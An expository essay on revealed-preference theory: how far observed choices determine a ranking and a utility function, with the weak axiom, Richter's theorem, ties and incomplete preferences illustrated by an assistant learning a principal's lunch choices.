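# Recovering a utility function from observed choices, and how far the result is unique

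## Choices, preferences and the numbers that represent them

Economists and decision theorists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every option and gives higher numbers to the options the person prefers. Observers can't measure these numbers directly, but they can see what the person chooses. Revealed-preference theory, a branch of economics that dates from the 1930s, studies how much of the utility function these choices determine.

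A woman eats lunch at the same canteen every working day, and the dishes change from day to day. An assistant writes down what the canteen offered and what she took. Next month the assistant will have to order for her, sometimes from combinations of dishes that she never faced. She is the principal, the person whose choices the assistant observes and for whom the assistant will later choose. The assistant would like to know which dish she would take, and also how much she would mind getting her second choice, in order to judge whether it is worth walking to another canteen. The assistant can use the record of her lunches to predict quite well which dish she would take, but can learn hardly anything from it about how much she would mind getting her second choice.

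### From a record of picks to a ranking

A menu, or feasible set, is the collection of options the principal can choose from on one occasion. A choice function C assigns to each menu A a single member C(A), the dish she takes. Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, treats a choice function as the answers to a hypothetical questionnaire with one question for every possible menu, and points out that an observer sees at most a few of the answers. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, so several years of lunches could leave most of the questions unanswered.

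A choice correspondence holds more information than a choice function because it lists every option in each menu that the principal would accept as best. If curry and lasagne suit her equally well, the correspondence lists both, while the choice function lists only the one she took. In the lecture slides *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean starts from a complete choice correspondence because it makes the theory easier, but calls the assumption undesirable.

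A preference relation ranks the options by "at least as good as", written x ≿ y. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options at least one is at least as good as the other, and transitive, meaning that x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z. When x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x does not, the principal strictly prefers x (x ≻ y); when both hold, she is indifferent (x ∼ y). The relation does not record strength of feeling. Rubinstein also introduces preferences through a questionnaire, which does not allow the answers "I love x and I hate y" or "I don't know".

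Transitivity is an assumption about people's preferences that can fail. Rubinstein asked 458 students to compare nine travel packages two at a time. Only 57 gave answers free of intransitivities, and the median student had seven intransitive triples. Many of the violations involved two packages whose descriptions differed only in the order of their features, so part of the result comes from how people read descriptions. Someone choosing among familiar lunches may well choose more consistently.

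A utility function u represents the preference relation when x ≿ y holds exactly if u(x) ≥ u(y). A preference or utility function rationalises a record of choices if it ranks every dish the principal took among the best on that day's menu. If the record is a choice correspondence, the dishes listed for each menu must be all of the best ones and no others. A feature of the ranking is identified if all the preferences or utility functions that the observer allows and that rationalise the record agree on it. For example, the ranking of curry above soup can be identified even if the position of lasagne is not.

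A ranking can rationalise choices without explaining them. Suppose the principal goes through the dishes in alphabetical order and takes the first one that is good enough, or the last one if none is. Herbert Simon named this procedure satisficing, and Rubinstein shows that it can be rationalised by a ranking that puts the acceptable dishes on top in alphabetical order and the unacceptable ones below in reverse alphabetical order. With that ranking, the assistant would predict every choice correctly. But it would also conclude that she likes curry better than lasagne, when both are good enough and she takes curry only because it comes first alphabetically.

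### One ranking, many utility functions

Suppose u represents the principal's preference relation. Another function v represents the same relation exactly when, for some function f that is strictly increasing on the range of u (the set of values u takes), v(x) = f(u(x)) for every option x.

If f is strictly increasing on the range of u and v(x) = f(u(x)), then v(x) ≥ v(y) holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x ≿ y, so v represents the relation. Conversely, suppose u and v both represent the relation. We can define f on the range of u by f(u(x)) = v(x). This assigns a single value to each u-value, even when two options share it, because u(x) = u(y) implies x ∼ y, and so v(x) = v(y). The function f is strictly increasing because u(x) > u(y) implies x ≻ y, and so v(x) > v(y).

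The words "on the range of u" are needed because a strictly monotonic f with v(x) = f(u(x)) cannot always be defined on the whole real line. Rubinstein sets students the exercise of deciding whether it can. For a counterexample, let the options be the real numbers, with more always better. Let v(x) = x, and let u(x) = x for x ≤ 0 and x + 1 for x > 0. Both functions represent the ranking. Then f must send 0 to 0 and 1 + ε to ε for every positive ε, so f(½) would have to be larger than 0 and smaller than every positive number, which is impossible. This problem cannot arise with finitely many options.

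Economists summarise the result by saying that u is unique up to monotone transformation, and they call such a utility function ordinal.

| Dish | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lasagne | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Curry | 3 | 100 | 3 |

The function f with f(1) = 1, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 100 turns u into v, and the two lead to the same pick from every menu of these dishes. No strictly increasing function turns u into w, because w puts soup above lasagne. The step from lasagne to curry is as large as the step from soup to lasagne under u, but 98 times as large under v. The assistant cannot find out which of u and v is right by recording more lunches. Dean concludes that it is pointless to design a test of whether one snack has twice the utility of another, because if any utility function fits the data, some fitting function makes the statement true and another makes it false.

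This limit concerns the evidence, and the principal may in fact like curry enormously more than lasagne. Rubinstein distinguishes numbers that produce a ranking, such as heights for someone who prefers the taller basketball player, from numbers that an observer builds from the ranking. Heights have a meaning apart from the ranking, but the observer's numbers do not. The assistant can still learn whether curry is worth a ten-minute walk if "curry after a ten-minute walk" and "lasagne here" appear on the same menu, but this only adds a comparison to the ranking and does not measure the gap. Giving the gaps themselves a meaning requires a different kind of data or further assumptions, as with choices among gambles, which can fix utility up to the choice of zero point and unit.

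### Three questions that are easy to run together

An observer with a record of choices may want to know whether any utility function fits it, whether only one ranking fits it, and whether the utility numbers mean anything beyond the ranking. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Sometimes no utility function fits the observed choices. Suppose the assistant knows that each pick was the only acceptable one, and that the principal took curry over lasagne, lasagne over soup, and soup over curry. A utility function would then need u(curry) > u(lasagne) > u(soup) > u(curry), which is impossible. If the assistant did not know that there were no ties, a function that gives all three dishes the same number would rationalise these picks and any others.

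Whether any ranking fits the choices also depends on how the observer defines the options. Rubinstein retells a story from Luce and Raiffa about a diner who chooses chicken when the menu is steak tartare and chicken, but steak tartare when the menu also has frog legs. No strict ranking of the three dishes produces both choices. The diner's reasoning is sensible, since a kitchen that serves frog legs probably has a skilled chef, and raw steak from a poor cook is a risk. If the observer treats "steak tartare from a kitchen that serves frog legs" as a separate option, a ranking fits again. But if the description of every option includes its menu, every possible choice function has a ranking that rationalises it, so the observer learns nothing from finding a ranking that fits.

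More than one ranking can fit a record of choices perfectly. Suppose the assistant knows only that the principal once chose curry from a menu of curry, lasagne and soup, and that neither of the other dishes was acceptable. Curry then ranks first, but the order of lasagne and soup is unknown. A complete choice correspondence that fits some ranking fits only one, because x ≿ y must hold exactly when x is among the acceptable options on the menu {x, y}, so the two-option menus settle every comparison. Dean regards preference maximisation as in some sense the more honest model because such data have a unique representation as a preference relation but not as a utility function.

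Observing more lunch choices can settle the ranking but not the sizes of the differences between utility numbers, because any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers represents the same ranking.

### When a ranking has a utility function

We have so far assumed that some u represents the principal's ranking. Such a u always exists when there are finitely many options. We can construct it by giving 1 to the worst dishes, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on until none is left.

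The same holds when the options are countable, meaning that they can be arranged in a finite or endless list x₁, x₂, x₃, and so on. The first option, x₁, gets the number 0, and the others get their numbers in order. An option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other option gets a number strictly between those of the earlier options that are worse and those of the earlier options that are better, with −1 and 1 as the outer limits. Such a number always exists because only finitely many options come earlier. A relation that lacks completeness or transitivity cannot have a utility function, because the order of the real numbers is complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* therefore states the theorem that a relation on a finite or countable set has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive.

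On larger sets, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. Suppose a dish is described by its healthiness and taste, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. The principal always takes the healthier dish and considers taste only when two dishes are equally healthy. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete and transitive, but it has no utility function.

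To see why, suppose that u did represent it. For each level of healthiness a, the dish (a, 1) beats (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and some rational number q(a) lies between them. Now take a higher level b. Even the worst-tasting dish at b beats the best-tasting dish at a, so u(b, 0) is greater than u(a, 1), and q(b) is therefore greater than q(a). Every real number between 0 and 1 would then have a different rational number assigned to it. But the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not, which is a contradiction. The version in Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* needs only two levels of the secondary criterion, so the contradiction comes from the continuum of levels in the primary one.

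A principal can hold this ranking consistently, but single real numbers cannot represent it. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) let utility be a vector of numbers, with vectors compared in dictionary (lexicographic) order, and showed that such a utility can represent an ordering of any set of alternatives. Michael Mandler later went further and showed that any preference is equivalent to a lexicographic ordering of yes-or-no criteria.

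Economists usually rely on the continuity condition in Gerard Debreu's 1954 theorem to represent a preference with a single number. A preference is continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every option close enough to x is better than every option close enough to y. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous, because the dish (1, 1) beats (1, 0), but any dish less healthy than (1, 1), however close to it, loses to (1, 0). Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function on a wide class of spaces, including every convex set of bundles of n goods.

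The proof lists a countable set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option, such as those with rational coordinates, and numbers them one by one as in the countable case. It then gives each remaining option the least upper bound of the numbers of the listed options that are worse than it. By continuity, whenever x ≻ y there are listed options strictly between the two, so x gets a higher number than y. To make u itself continuous, Rubinstein chooses the numbers for the listed options so that they leave no gaps.

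A preference can have a utility function without being continuous. For example, a principal who cares only about the number of whole dumplings on the plate, and ignores any fraction, has a discontinuous preference over quantities, but the number of whole dumplings is a utility function for it. A utility function exists exactly when some countable set of options is order-dense, meaning that whenever x ≻ y, the set has a member z with x ≿ z ≿ y. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) describes this condition as well known. The assistant in the canteen can ignore both continuity and order-density when ordering from dishes already on the record, because there are finitely many of them. When the assistant extends the ranking to a continuum of possible dishes, it assumes continuity, which no finite record of picks from finite menus could refute.

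### From Pareto to Samuelson

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of satisfaction that one might in principle measure. Vilfredo Pareto departed from this view in about 1900. According to the historical chapter *Ordinal Utility*, he made preference the fundamental notion and treated utility as a numerical index of it. Franz Čuhel and Ludwig von Mises reached an ordinal view independently in Austria, in a debate with Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who believed that one could find a unit for utility. The idea that differences between utilities might have a meaning survived, and *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* traces it to a discussion that Pareto himself began about whether people can rank transitions from one combination of goods to another.

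In 1938, Paul Samuelson argued that economists had given up the psychological content of utility, and that what remained of the concept gave only circular explanations of behaviour. He proposed basing consumer theory on postulates about choices alone. The central postulate is that a consumer who buys bundle x when y is affordable does not buy y on another occasion when x is affordable. The menus here are budget sets, which contain all the bundles a buyer can afford at given prices. They later became the standard material for testing the theory.

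Samuelson first presented this as an alternative to utility theory. Later work showed that suitably strengthened versions of the postulate hold exactly when some ranking rationalises the choices, and by 1950 Samuelson regarded the equivalence as a vindication. One can equally read it as a defeat, since a theory equivalent to utility theory does not really eliminate utility. Either way, the equivalence helps an observer who wants to recover a ranking from behaviour, because the observer can test the choices themselves instead of searching through all possible rankings.

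## How choices from different menus narrow down the ranking

Suppose the canteen serves four dishes, a, b, c and d, and the assistant knows that the principal is never indifferent between two of them. On Monday the menu is {a, b, c} and she takes a. On Tuesday it is {b, c, d} and she takes b. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four dishes, only eight put a above both b and c, as Monday's choice requires. Tuesday's choice also requires b to be above c and d, which leaves two rankings: a, b, c, d and a, b, d, c.

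The principal never saw a and d on the same menu, but both rankings that fit her choices put a above d. This follows from transitivity, because she chose a over b on Monday and b over d on Tuesday. Only the order of c and d remains open, and her choice from {c, d} would settle it. That is one of the nine menus she has not yet faced, out of 11 with at least two dishes. The other eight would add nothing to the ranking, because under both rankings she takes a from any menu that includes it, and b from any menu with b but not a. Her choices from those eight could still show that she has no such ranking, for instance if she took d from {a, d}.

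A pick from a menu of k options gives k − 1 comparisons, each between the option she took and one she left. It doesn't show how she ranks the options she left against each other. Comparisons from different menus form a chain when she leaves an option on one occasion and takes it on another, as she did with b. If she had taken d on Tuesday, the two picks would not have formed a chain, and four rankings would have remained possible, with the order of a and d and the order of b and c both undetermined.

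### When the comparisons fit together

The comparisons are useful only if some ranking contains them all. Samuelson's postulate about consumers, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, tests this. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, counts four possible readings of the axiom when the chooser may find more than one option acceptable. In the most common one, if menus A and B both contain x and y, x is acceptable from A, and y is acceptable from B, then x must also be acceptable from B.

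Dean splits the axiom into two conditions that economists associate with Amartya Sen. Condition alpha requires that an option acceptable from a large menu stay acceptable from any smaller menu that still contains it. Condition beta requires that if two options are both acceptable from a small menu, then in any larger menu containing them, either both are acceptable or neither is. Beta therefore restricts choices only when some menu has more than one acceptable option. Suppose someone would accept either option from every pair of x, y and z, but only x or y from all three. This satisfies alpha but violates beta, because z ties with x in a pair and loses to it in the larger menu.

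If the record covers every menu, alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom. To derive the axiom, suppose x is acceptable from A, y is acceptable from B, and both menus contain both options. Alpha implies that x and y are both acceptable from {x, y}. Since y is acceptable from the larger menu B, beta implies that x is acceptable from B too.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that if the record covers every finite menu, the choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when some ranking rationalises them. As Border points out, the proof needs only the menus with two or three options. The pairs supply the comparisons, and the triples ensure that these are transitive. Without the triples, choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a cycle. If the principal takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, she satisfies the axiom, because no two options appear together on more than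 one menu. If the canteen then serves {x, y, z}, any pick will violate the axiom. Taking x, for example, would contradict her earlier choice of z over x.

A canteen with ten dishes has 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the assistant will not see them all. In 1966, Marcel Richter found the condition under which choices from an arbitrary collection of menus fit a ranking. An option x is directly revealed as good as y if x was acceptable from a menu that contained y, and indirectly revealed as good as y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y. Richter's congruence axiom requires that if x is indirectly revealed as good as y, and y is acceptable from a menu that contains x, then x is acceptable from that menu too. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) state his theorem in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. A choice correspondence on any collection of menus satisfies the axiom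 if and only if there is a complete and transitive preference under which the acceptable options on each menu are exactly the best ones. Without ties, the axiom only rules out cycles in the comparisons.

Even when the record covers every budget set, the weak axiom may not rule out revealed-preference cycles among three or more bundles. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, report that it rules out these cycles when there are two goods but not when there are three or more.

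### What all the fitting rankings agree on

In general, as in the four-dish example, the identified comparisons are those that the picks give directly and those that follow by transitivity. Suppose there are no ties and no chain of revealed comparisons connects x and y in either direction. We can then put x above y without creating a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain from y back to x. This also puts everything above x over everything below y. We can settle the remaining open pairs in the same way until the ranking is complete. But we could equally have started by putting y above x. Rankings that fit the record can therefore place either one higher, so the record does not identify their order.

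With finitely many options, this procedure ends. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a complete extension also exists for infinite sets, and the proof in Bossert and Suzumura uses the axiom of choice. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller showed in 1941 that the complete extensions of a partial order all agree on exactly the comparisons already in it. The assistant therefore can't infer another comparison from the same picks without a further assumption, however well it analyzes them.

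The assistant may be able to predict many choices while knowing little about the ranking. One pick from a menu of all ten dishes settles nine of the 45 pairwise comparisons and leaves 362,880 possible rankings. But the assistant can now predict the pick from every menu that contains the winning dish, which is 511 of the 1,013 menus with at least two dishes. It can predict the pick from a menu exactly when the revealed comparisons place one dish above all the others on that menu. Otherwise, the menu has at least two dishes that no other dish on it is known to beat, and each is the best on the menu under some ranking that fits the observed choices.

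### How many questions a full ranking takes

If the assistant can question the principal instead of waiting for the canteen to serve the right menus, the number of questions needed depends on whether the assistant can use earlier answers to choose later questions. An assistant who writes the whole list of pairwise questions in advance must include all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of the n dishes, because any two dishes might be neighbours in her ranking, with no third dish between them from which to infer their order by transitivity.

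An assistant who can choose each question based on earlier answers needs far fewer. The assistant places each new dish in the list already ranked by comparing it with the middle dish, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is clear. This takes at most 25 questions instead of 45 for ten dishes, and at most 573 instead of 4,950 for a hundred. The number grows roughly as n log n for n dishes. No other method can do much better, because there are n! possible rankings and no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. The worst case therefore requires at least log₂(n!) questions, which rounds up to 22 for ten dishes and 525 for a hundred.

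Larger menus reduce the number of picks further. The principal can pick from all ten dishes, then from the other nine, and so on, which gives the full ranking in nine picks. Nine is the minimum because the ranking has nine pairs of neighbouring dishes, and one pick can settle only the pair formed by the dish she takes and the dish just below it. However, choosing from long menus is harder, and she may overlook a dish.

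Another risk is that answers to pairwise questions can form a consistent ranking that fails to predict choices from larger menus. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) describes a shopper who, in pairs, chooses apples over everything else, finds bananas and kiwis equally good, and chooses either of them over dates. These answers rank apples first and dates last. But from all four fruits, the shopper would accept apples or dates. An assistant who asked only about pairs would wrongly predict that the shopper would accept only apples.

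Schenone also gives an example of the opposite failure. A traveller chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of these cities. From all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea. The pairwise choices do not form a ranking, because in a ranking two cities tied with Korea would also be tied with each other. Yet they correctly predict the choice from the full menu, because only Brussels loses a comparison. The people in both examples violate the weak axiom, so an observer who learns only that the axiom has failed does not know whether pairwise choices still predict choices from larger menus.

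### Assumptions that settle comparisons nobody observed

Economists usually assume more than transitivity. In *Revealed Invariant Preference*, Caradonna and Chambers (2024) study what they call invariance axioms, which require that changing two options in the same way never alters the preference between them. Quasilinearity is one such axiom, where the change is adding the same amount of money to both options. If the principal chooses curry alone over lasagne with £2, quasilinearity implies that she would also choose curry with £10 over lasagne with £12. The same holds for any other sum added to both, so her one choice settles infinitely many comparisons.

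Stationarity requires that delaying two rewards by the same time leave the preference between them unchanged. In an example from Caradonna and Chambers, a person prefers an apple in one day to a banana in two days, and also prefers an apple in two days to a banana in one day. Nobody has asked about fruit today, and transitivity alone leaves that comparison open. Suppose that a banana today were at least as good as an apple today. By stationarity, the same would hold for fruit in one day and for fruit in two days. We would then have

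apple in 1 day ≻ banana in 2 days ≿ apple in 2 days ≻ banana in 1 day ≿ apple in 1 day,

which is a cycle. Every stationary ranking that fits the two choices therefore puts the apple above the banana today, and also at every later date when both arrive together.

The same reasoning can rule out every stationary ranking. In a later version of the paper, Caradonna and Chambers (2025) replace the apple and the banana with socks and wine, and add a third observation that the person prefers wine today to socks today. The three choices contain no cycle, so by Richter's theorem some complete and transitive ranking fits them. No stationary ranking does, because under stationarity the first two choices imply that socks today rank above wine today.

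Delays can be applied in any order with the same result, and so can additions of money. For axioms that require a ranking to be invariant under such changes, Caradonna and Chambers prove a simple test. The observer applies every permitted change to every observed comparison and looks for a cycle in the resulting comparisons. An invariant ranking fits the data if and only if there is no cycle. Richter's theorem is the special case in which the only permitted change leaves every option as it is.

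The test is not enough when the order of the changes matters. Suppose a person ranks endless sequences of prizes, and putting the same prize in front of two sequences never changes the preference between them. The person prefers prize a followed by sequence x to prize b followed by sequence y, and also b followed by x to a followed by y. If y were at least as good as x, these two choices would produce a cycle like the one with the fruit, so x must be better than y. If the person also makes two such choices with prizes c and d in place of a and b, and with x and y swapped, the same argument implies that y is better than x. No invariant ranking fits all four choices, yet applying the permitted changes to them produces no cycle.

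Caradonna and Chambers detect such contradictions with a rule adapted from automated theorem proving. Suppose one restriction forbids P and Q from holding together, and another forbids not-P and R from holding together. Since either P or not-P must hold, Q and R cannot hold together. Caradonna and Chambers prove that applying this rule repeatedly exposes a contradiction whenever no invariant ranking fits. When some invariant ranking does fit, the rule also yields every comparison that all such rankings share. They acknowledge that their general condition may be hard to check in practice.

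The extra comparisons are reliable only if the principal's preferences are quasilinear. A principal who is short of cash may choose the lasagne and the £2 this week, but the curry once her wages arrive. If the assistant has a record of only one of those weeks, a quasilinear utility function will fit that record perfectly but predict the wrong choice in the other week.

### When the menu changes the option

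So far a dish has counted as the same option on every menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura quote his example of a dinner guest who, out of politeness, leaves the last apple in the basket and takes nothing, but would have taken that apple if the basket had held two. This violates alpha, since the apple is acceptable from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Unlike the diner who orders steak tartare after seeing frog legs on the menu, the guest learns nothing about the apple from the rest of the menu.

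A principal's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still mislead the assistant observing them. If she always chose the dish she liked least, her choices would be consistent, because they would maximise the negative of her utility function, and the assistant would infer her ranking in reverse. To infer her preferences from her choices, the assistant has to assume that she is trying to get what she prefers, and the choices alone cannot establish this.

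One reply is to redescribe the options, as with the steak tartare, and treat "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" as different options. This removes the violation but doesn't settle which differences between menus make an option a different one. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic answer and rely on intuition and modelling skill.

Redescription also has a drawback, because splitting an option in two may break a link between menus. In the four-dish example, suppose the assistant treats b on Monday's menu and b on Tuesday's menu as different options. The record then shows that a beats Monday's b and that Tuesday's b beats d, but together these no longer imply that a ranks above d. If the assistant splits every dish by its menu, some ranking will fit any record, and the picks will imply nothing about menus the principal has not yet faced.

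Bossert and Suzumura describe an approach with a smaller drawback, in which the observer lists the options that a norm forbids on each menu and looks for a ranking under which every pick is the best of the permitted options. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, leaving it reveals nothing about how much the guest likes apples, while taking one of two apples shows that the guest prefers an apple to nothing. But the observer needs to know the norm from something other than the picks. If the observer could invent prohibitions after seeing the picks, they could forbid every option the chooser left, and any ranking would fit any record. The assistant can avoid this by deciding before it looks at the picks which features of a menu matter, such as whether a portion is the last one. It can then still use dishes that share those features to connect picks from different menus, and the picks can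 still contradict the assumption that the principal has a ranking.

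## Ties, indifference and options that cannot be compared

So far the assistant has usually known that the principal was never indifferent between two dishes. An ordinary record of lunches doesn't show this. If she takes curry when lasagne is on the menu, she finds curry at least as good as lasagne, but she may have liked them equally and taken one because she had to eat something. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, call this partial observability, because the observer sees one option the chooser found acceptable and does not learn whether there were others.

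### One set of picks, four rankings

Suppose the principal chooses x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and x from {x, z}. Only one ranking fits these choices if ties are ruled out, but four fit if ties are allowed.

| Ranking | Acceptable from {x, y} | Acceptable from {y, z} | Acceptable from {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y ≻ z | x | y | x |
| x ∼ y ≻ z | x, y | y | x |
| x ≻ y ∼ z | x | y, z | x |
| x ∼ y ∼ z | x, y | y, z | x, z |

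All four rows are compatible with the same three picks. If she had named every option she would accept, her answers would have differed from row to row, and the assistant would know which ranking is hers. The number of compatible rankings grows quickly with more options. If her picks from every menu drawn from ten dishes agree with one strict ranking, each of the nine neighbouring pairs in that ranking could still be a tie, so 2⁹ = 512 rankings fit.

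Total indifference, the last row of the table, causes the most trouble because it rationalises any record. An observer who allows for it can never identify a strict preference. Her choices can still identify ties. If she had taken z from {x, z} instead of x, we would have x ≿ y ≿ z ≿ x, and the only complete and transitive ranking that fits would make all three equal.

Nishimura and colleagues trace two branches of revealed-preference theory to this difference in what the observer sees. Richter's theorem assumes that the observer knows every acceptable option, but Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem about consumers needs only one purchase from each budget because it assumes that the buyer prefers more to less. Nishimura and colleagues point out that without some such assumption, no set of purchases could contradict the claim that the buyer maximizes utility.

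Mistaking a tie for a preference can do harm. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives an example in which three people vote on whether their community should plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each person may name only one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins even though the trees would have been better for Anna and no worse for anyone else. If voters may name both projects, Basel and Cora can name both, and the trees win by three votes to two.

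Letting people name several options doesn't always reveal their complete choice correspondence. Using one version of an experimental method for eliciting it, Bouacida recovered the complete correspondence for 18% of participants and bounded it for another 40%. Indifference was widespread among them.

### Assumptions that limit indifference

Economists who study purchases usually assume local nonsatiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the buyer strictly prefers. A buyer who always wants a little more of some good satisfies this assumption. It rules out total indifference and lets economists infer strict preferences from some purchases.

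Suppose the principal spends £10 on bundle x when bundle y costs £9. Some bundle y′, close enough to y to cost less than £10, is one she strictly prefers to y. She could have bought y′ but chose x, so x ≿ y′ ≻ y. If y had cost exactly £10, all the better bundles near it might have cost more than £10, and x and y could be tied.

Local nonsatiation needs options that can vary by small amounts. The canteen has no dish arbitrarily close to lasagne, but the assistant can create one by adding money. If the principal likes money and chooses curry over lasagne plus a 10p coin, she strictly prefers curry to lasagne. If she takes the lasagne and the coin, she may be indifferent between the dishes or prefer curry by less than 10p. Chambers and colleagues use a more general assumption, local strictness, under which every weak preference has a strict one close by. Gorno (2019), in *Revealed preference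 and identification*, also looks for classes of preferences that choices can identify under partial observability, and remarks that partial observability makes recovery much harder.

### When neither option is at least as good

This all assumes that the principal can compare any two options. If her preferences are incomplete, there are options x and y for which neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x holds. Danan (2005) explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that selecting x from {x, y} reveals x ≿ y only if preferences are complete. Someone who can't compare the two but has to choose will still take one of them, so any set of choices is consistent with total indecision, just as it is with total indifference.

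Philosophers and economists use the small-improvement test to distinguish indifference from incomparability. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies it to two bundles of fruit, x with 3 apples and 4 oranges and y with 1 apple and 7 oranges. Suppose the principal prefers neither, but thinks adding an orange to x would make a better bundle, x⁺. If she was indifferent between x and y, she must prefer x⁺ to y, because x⁺ ≻ x and x ∼ y together imply x⁺ ≻ y. If she prefers neither x⁺ nor y, she was not indifferent, and x and y are incomparable for her.

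The test relies on indifference being transitive, and people who can't notice small differences may violate this. Suppose the principal has a utility function but notices a difference only when it exceeds 1, and x, y and x⁺ have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1.2. She notices that x⁺ is better than x, but y seems equal to both, which is the same pattern that incomparability would produce. A second improvement can distinguish the two explanations. If x⁺⁺ is noticeably better than x⁺, its utility is above 2.2, so she will notice that it is better than y, whereas with incomparable options she may still be undecided after two or more improvements.

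van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this type reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and that one can argue they show such a problem only if the underlying relation is complete. This makes sense, because someone with complete preferences who fails the test has intransitive preferences, while someone with incomplete preferences may be perfectly consistent.

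The test also requires the principal to say that she has no preference. If she has to pick instead, she might take x over y on Monday and y over x⁺ on Tuesday. If an extra orange is always an improvement, no complete and transitive ranking fits these picks, because it would need x ≿ y ≿ x⁺ ≻ x. But they are compatible with a transitive preference that puts x⁺ above x and leaves y incomparable to both. Michael Mandler therefore separated choices from tastes in a 2005 article on incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) summarise the distinction by saying that choices are complete by construction but may be intransitive, while tastes may be incomplete but are transitive where they compare options.

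The principal's intransitive choices could leave her with one orange fewer than she started with if she swapped x⁺ for y and then y for x. She can avoid this by remembering that she gave up x⁺ and refusing anything worse than x⁺. An observer who sees only separate choices can't tell whether she would do this.

Preferences may be less orderly than this distinction assumes. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and intransitivity together in choices under uncertainty. It also notes that most theories drop either completeness or transitivity but not both, and that nobody has yet tested a standard model of choice under uncertainty that drops both.

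### Inferring indecision from acceptable options

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that the preferences revealed by choices need not be complete, contrary to common belief. In their theory, the chooser accepts each option on the menu unless she strictly prefers another one on it. When her preferences are complete, the options she accepts are the best ones.

Schenone's traveller, who would accept Amsterdam or Korea but not Brussels from the full menu, fits this theory. The traveller prefers Amsterdam to Brussels and can't compare Korea with either. These choices violate the weak axiom. The traveller would accept Brussels when the only alternative is Korea, so if Korea is acceptable from the full menu, the axiom requires Brussels to be acceptable too.

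Eliaz and Ok weaken the weak axiom. Their version requires the chooser to accept an option x from a menu if, for every option y accepted from that menu, the chooser has accepted x from some menu that also contained y. The weak axiom requires the chooser to accept x if this holds for even one such y. Brussels meets the condition for Korea but not for Amsterdam, so the weaker axiom allows the traveller to reject it.

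The traveller's choices also show that Brussels and Korea are not tied. Tied options are interchangeable, so whenever both are on the menu the chooser accepts both or rejects both. The traveller accepts both when they are the only options, but accepts only Korea of the two from the full menu. Amsterdam and Korea are both acceptable on every menu that contains them, but they aren't interchangeable either, because Brussels is unacceptable when paired with Amsterdam and acceptable when paired with Korea.

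This method can fail if two incomparable options stand in the same relation to every other option. Suppose the principal can't compare tea with coffee, prefers both to water, and has no other drinks to choose from. She will accept tea or coffee whenever both are available, just as she would if they were tied. Eliaz and Ok exclude such cases with a condition called regularity, which requires that for any two incomparable options, some third option is strictly ranked against one and incomparable to the other.

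Observed choices cannot test the assumption of regularity. Gerasimou points out that we can replace every tie in a regular preference with incomparability and predict the same choices, because the acceptable options depend only on strict preferences. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) adds that requiring regularity does not reduce the set of choice correspondences that the theory can rationalise. The method therefore separates ties from indecision only if the observer already accepts a convention about which pairs to call ties.

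Gerasimou offers a different method for cases where people can postpone a choice. In the dominant-choice model, a person takes an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee would then accept either, while someone who can't compare them would take neither as long as both are available. This difference in behaviour distinguishes indifference from incomparability, but only if people defer solely because of indecision.

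### Several utility functions that must agree

Incomplete preferences have no utility function, but a set of functions can represent them. In a multi-utility representation, x ≿ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. Two functions are enough for the traveller:

| Destination | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 3 | 2 |
| Brussels | 2 | 1 |
| Korea | 1 | 3 |

Both functions put Amsterdam above Brussels, but they disagree about Korea. Two options are tied only if every function gives them equal numbers.

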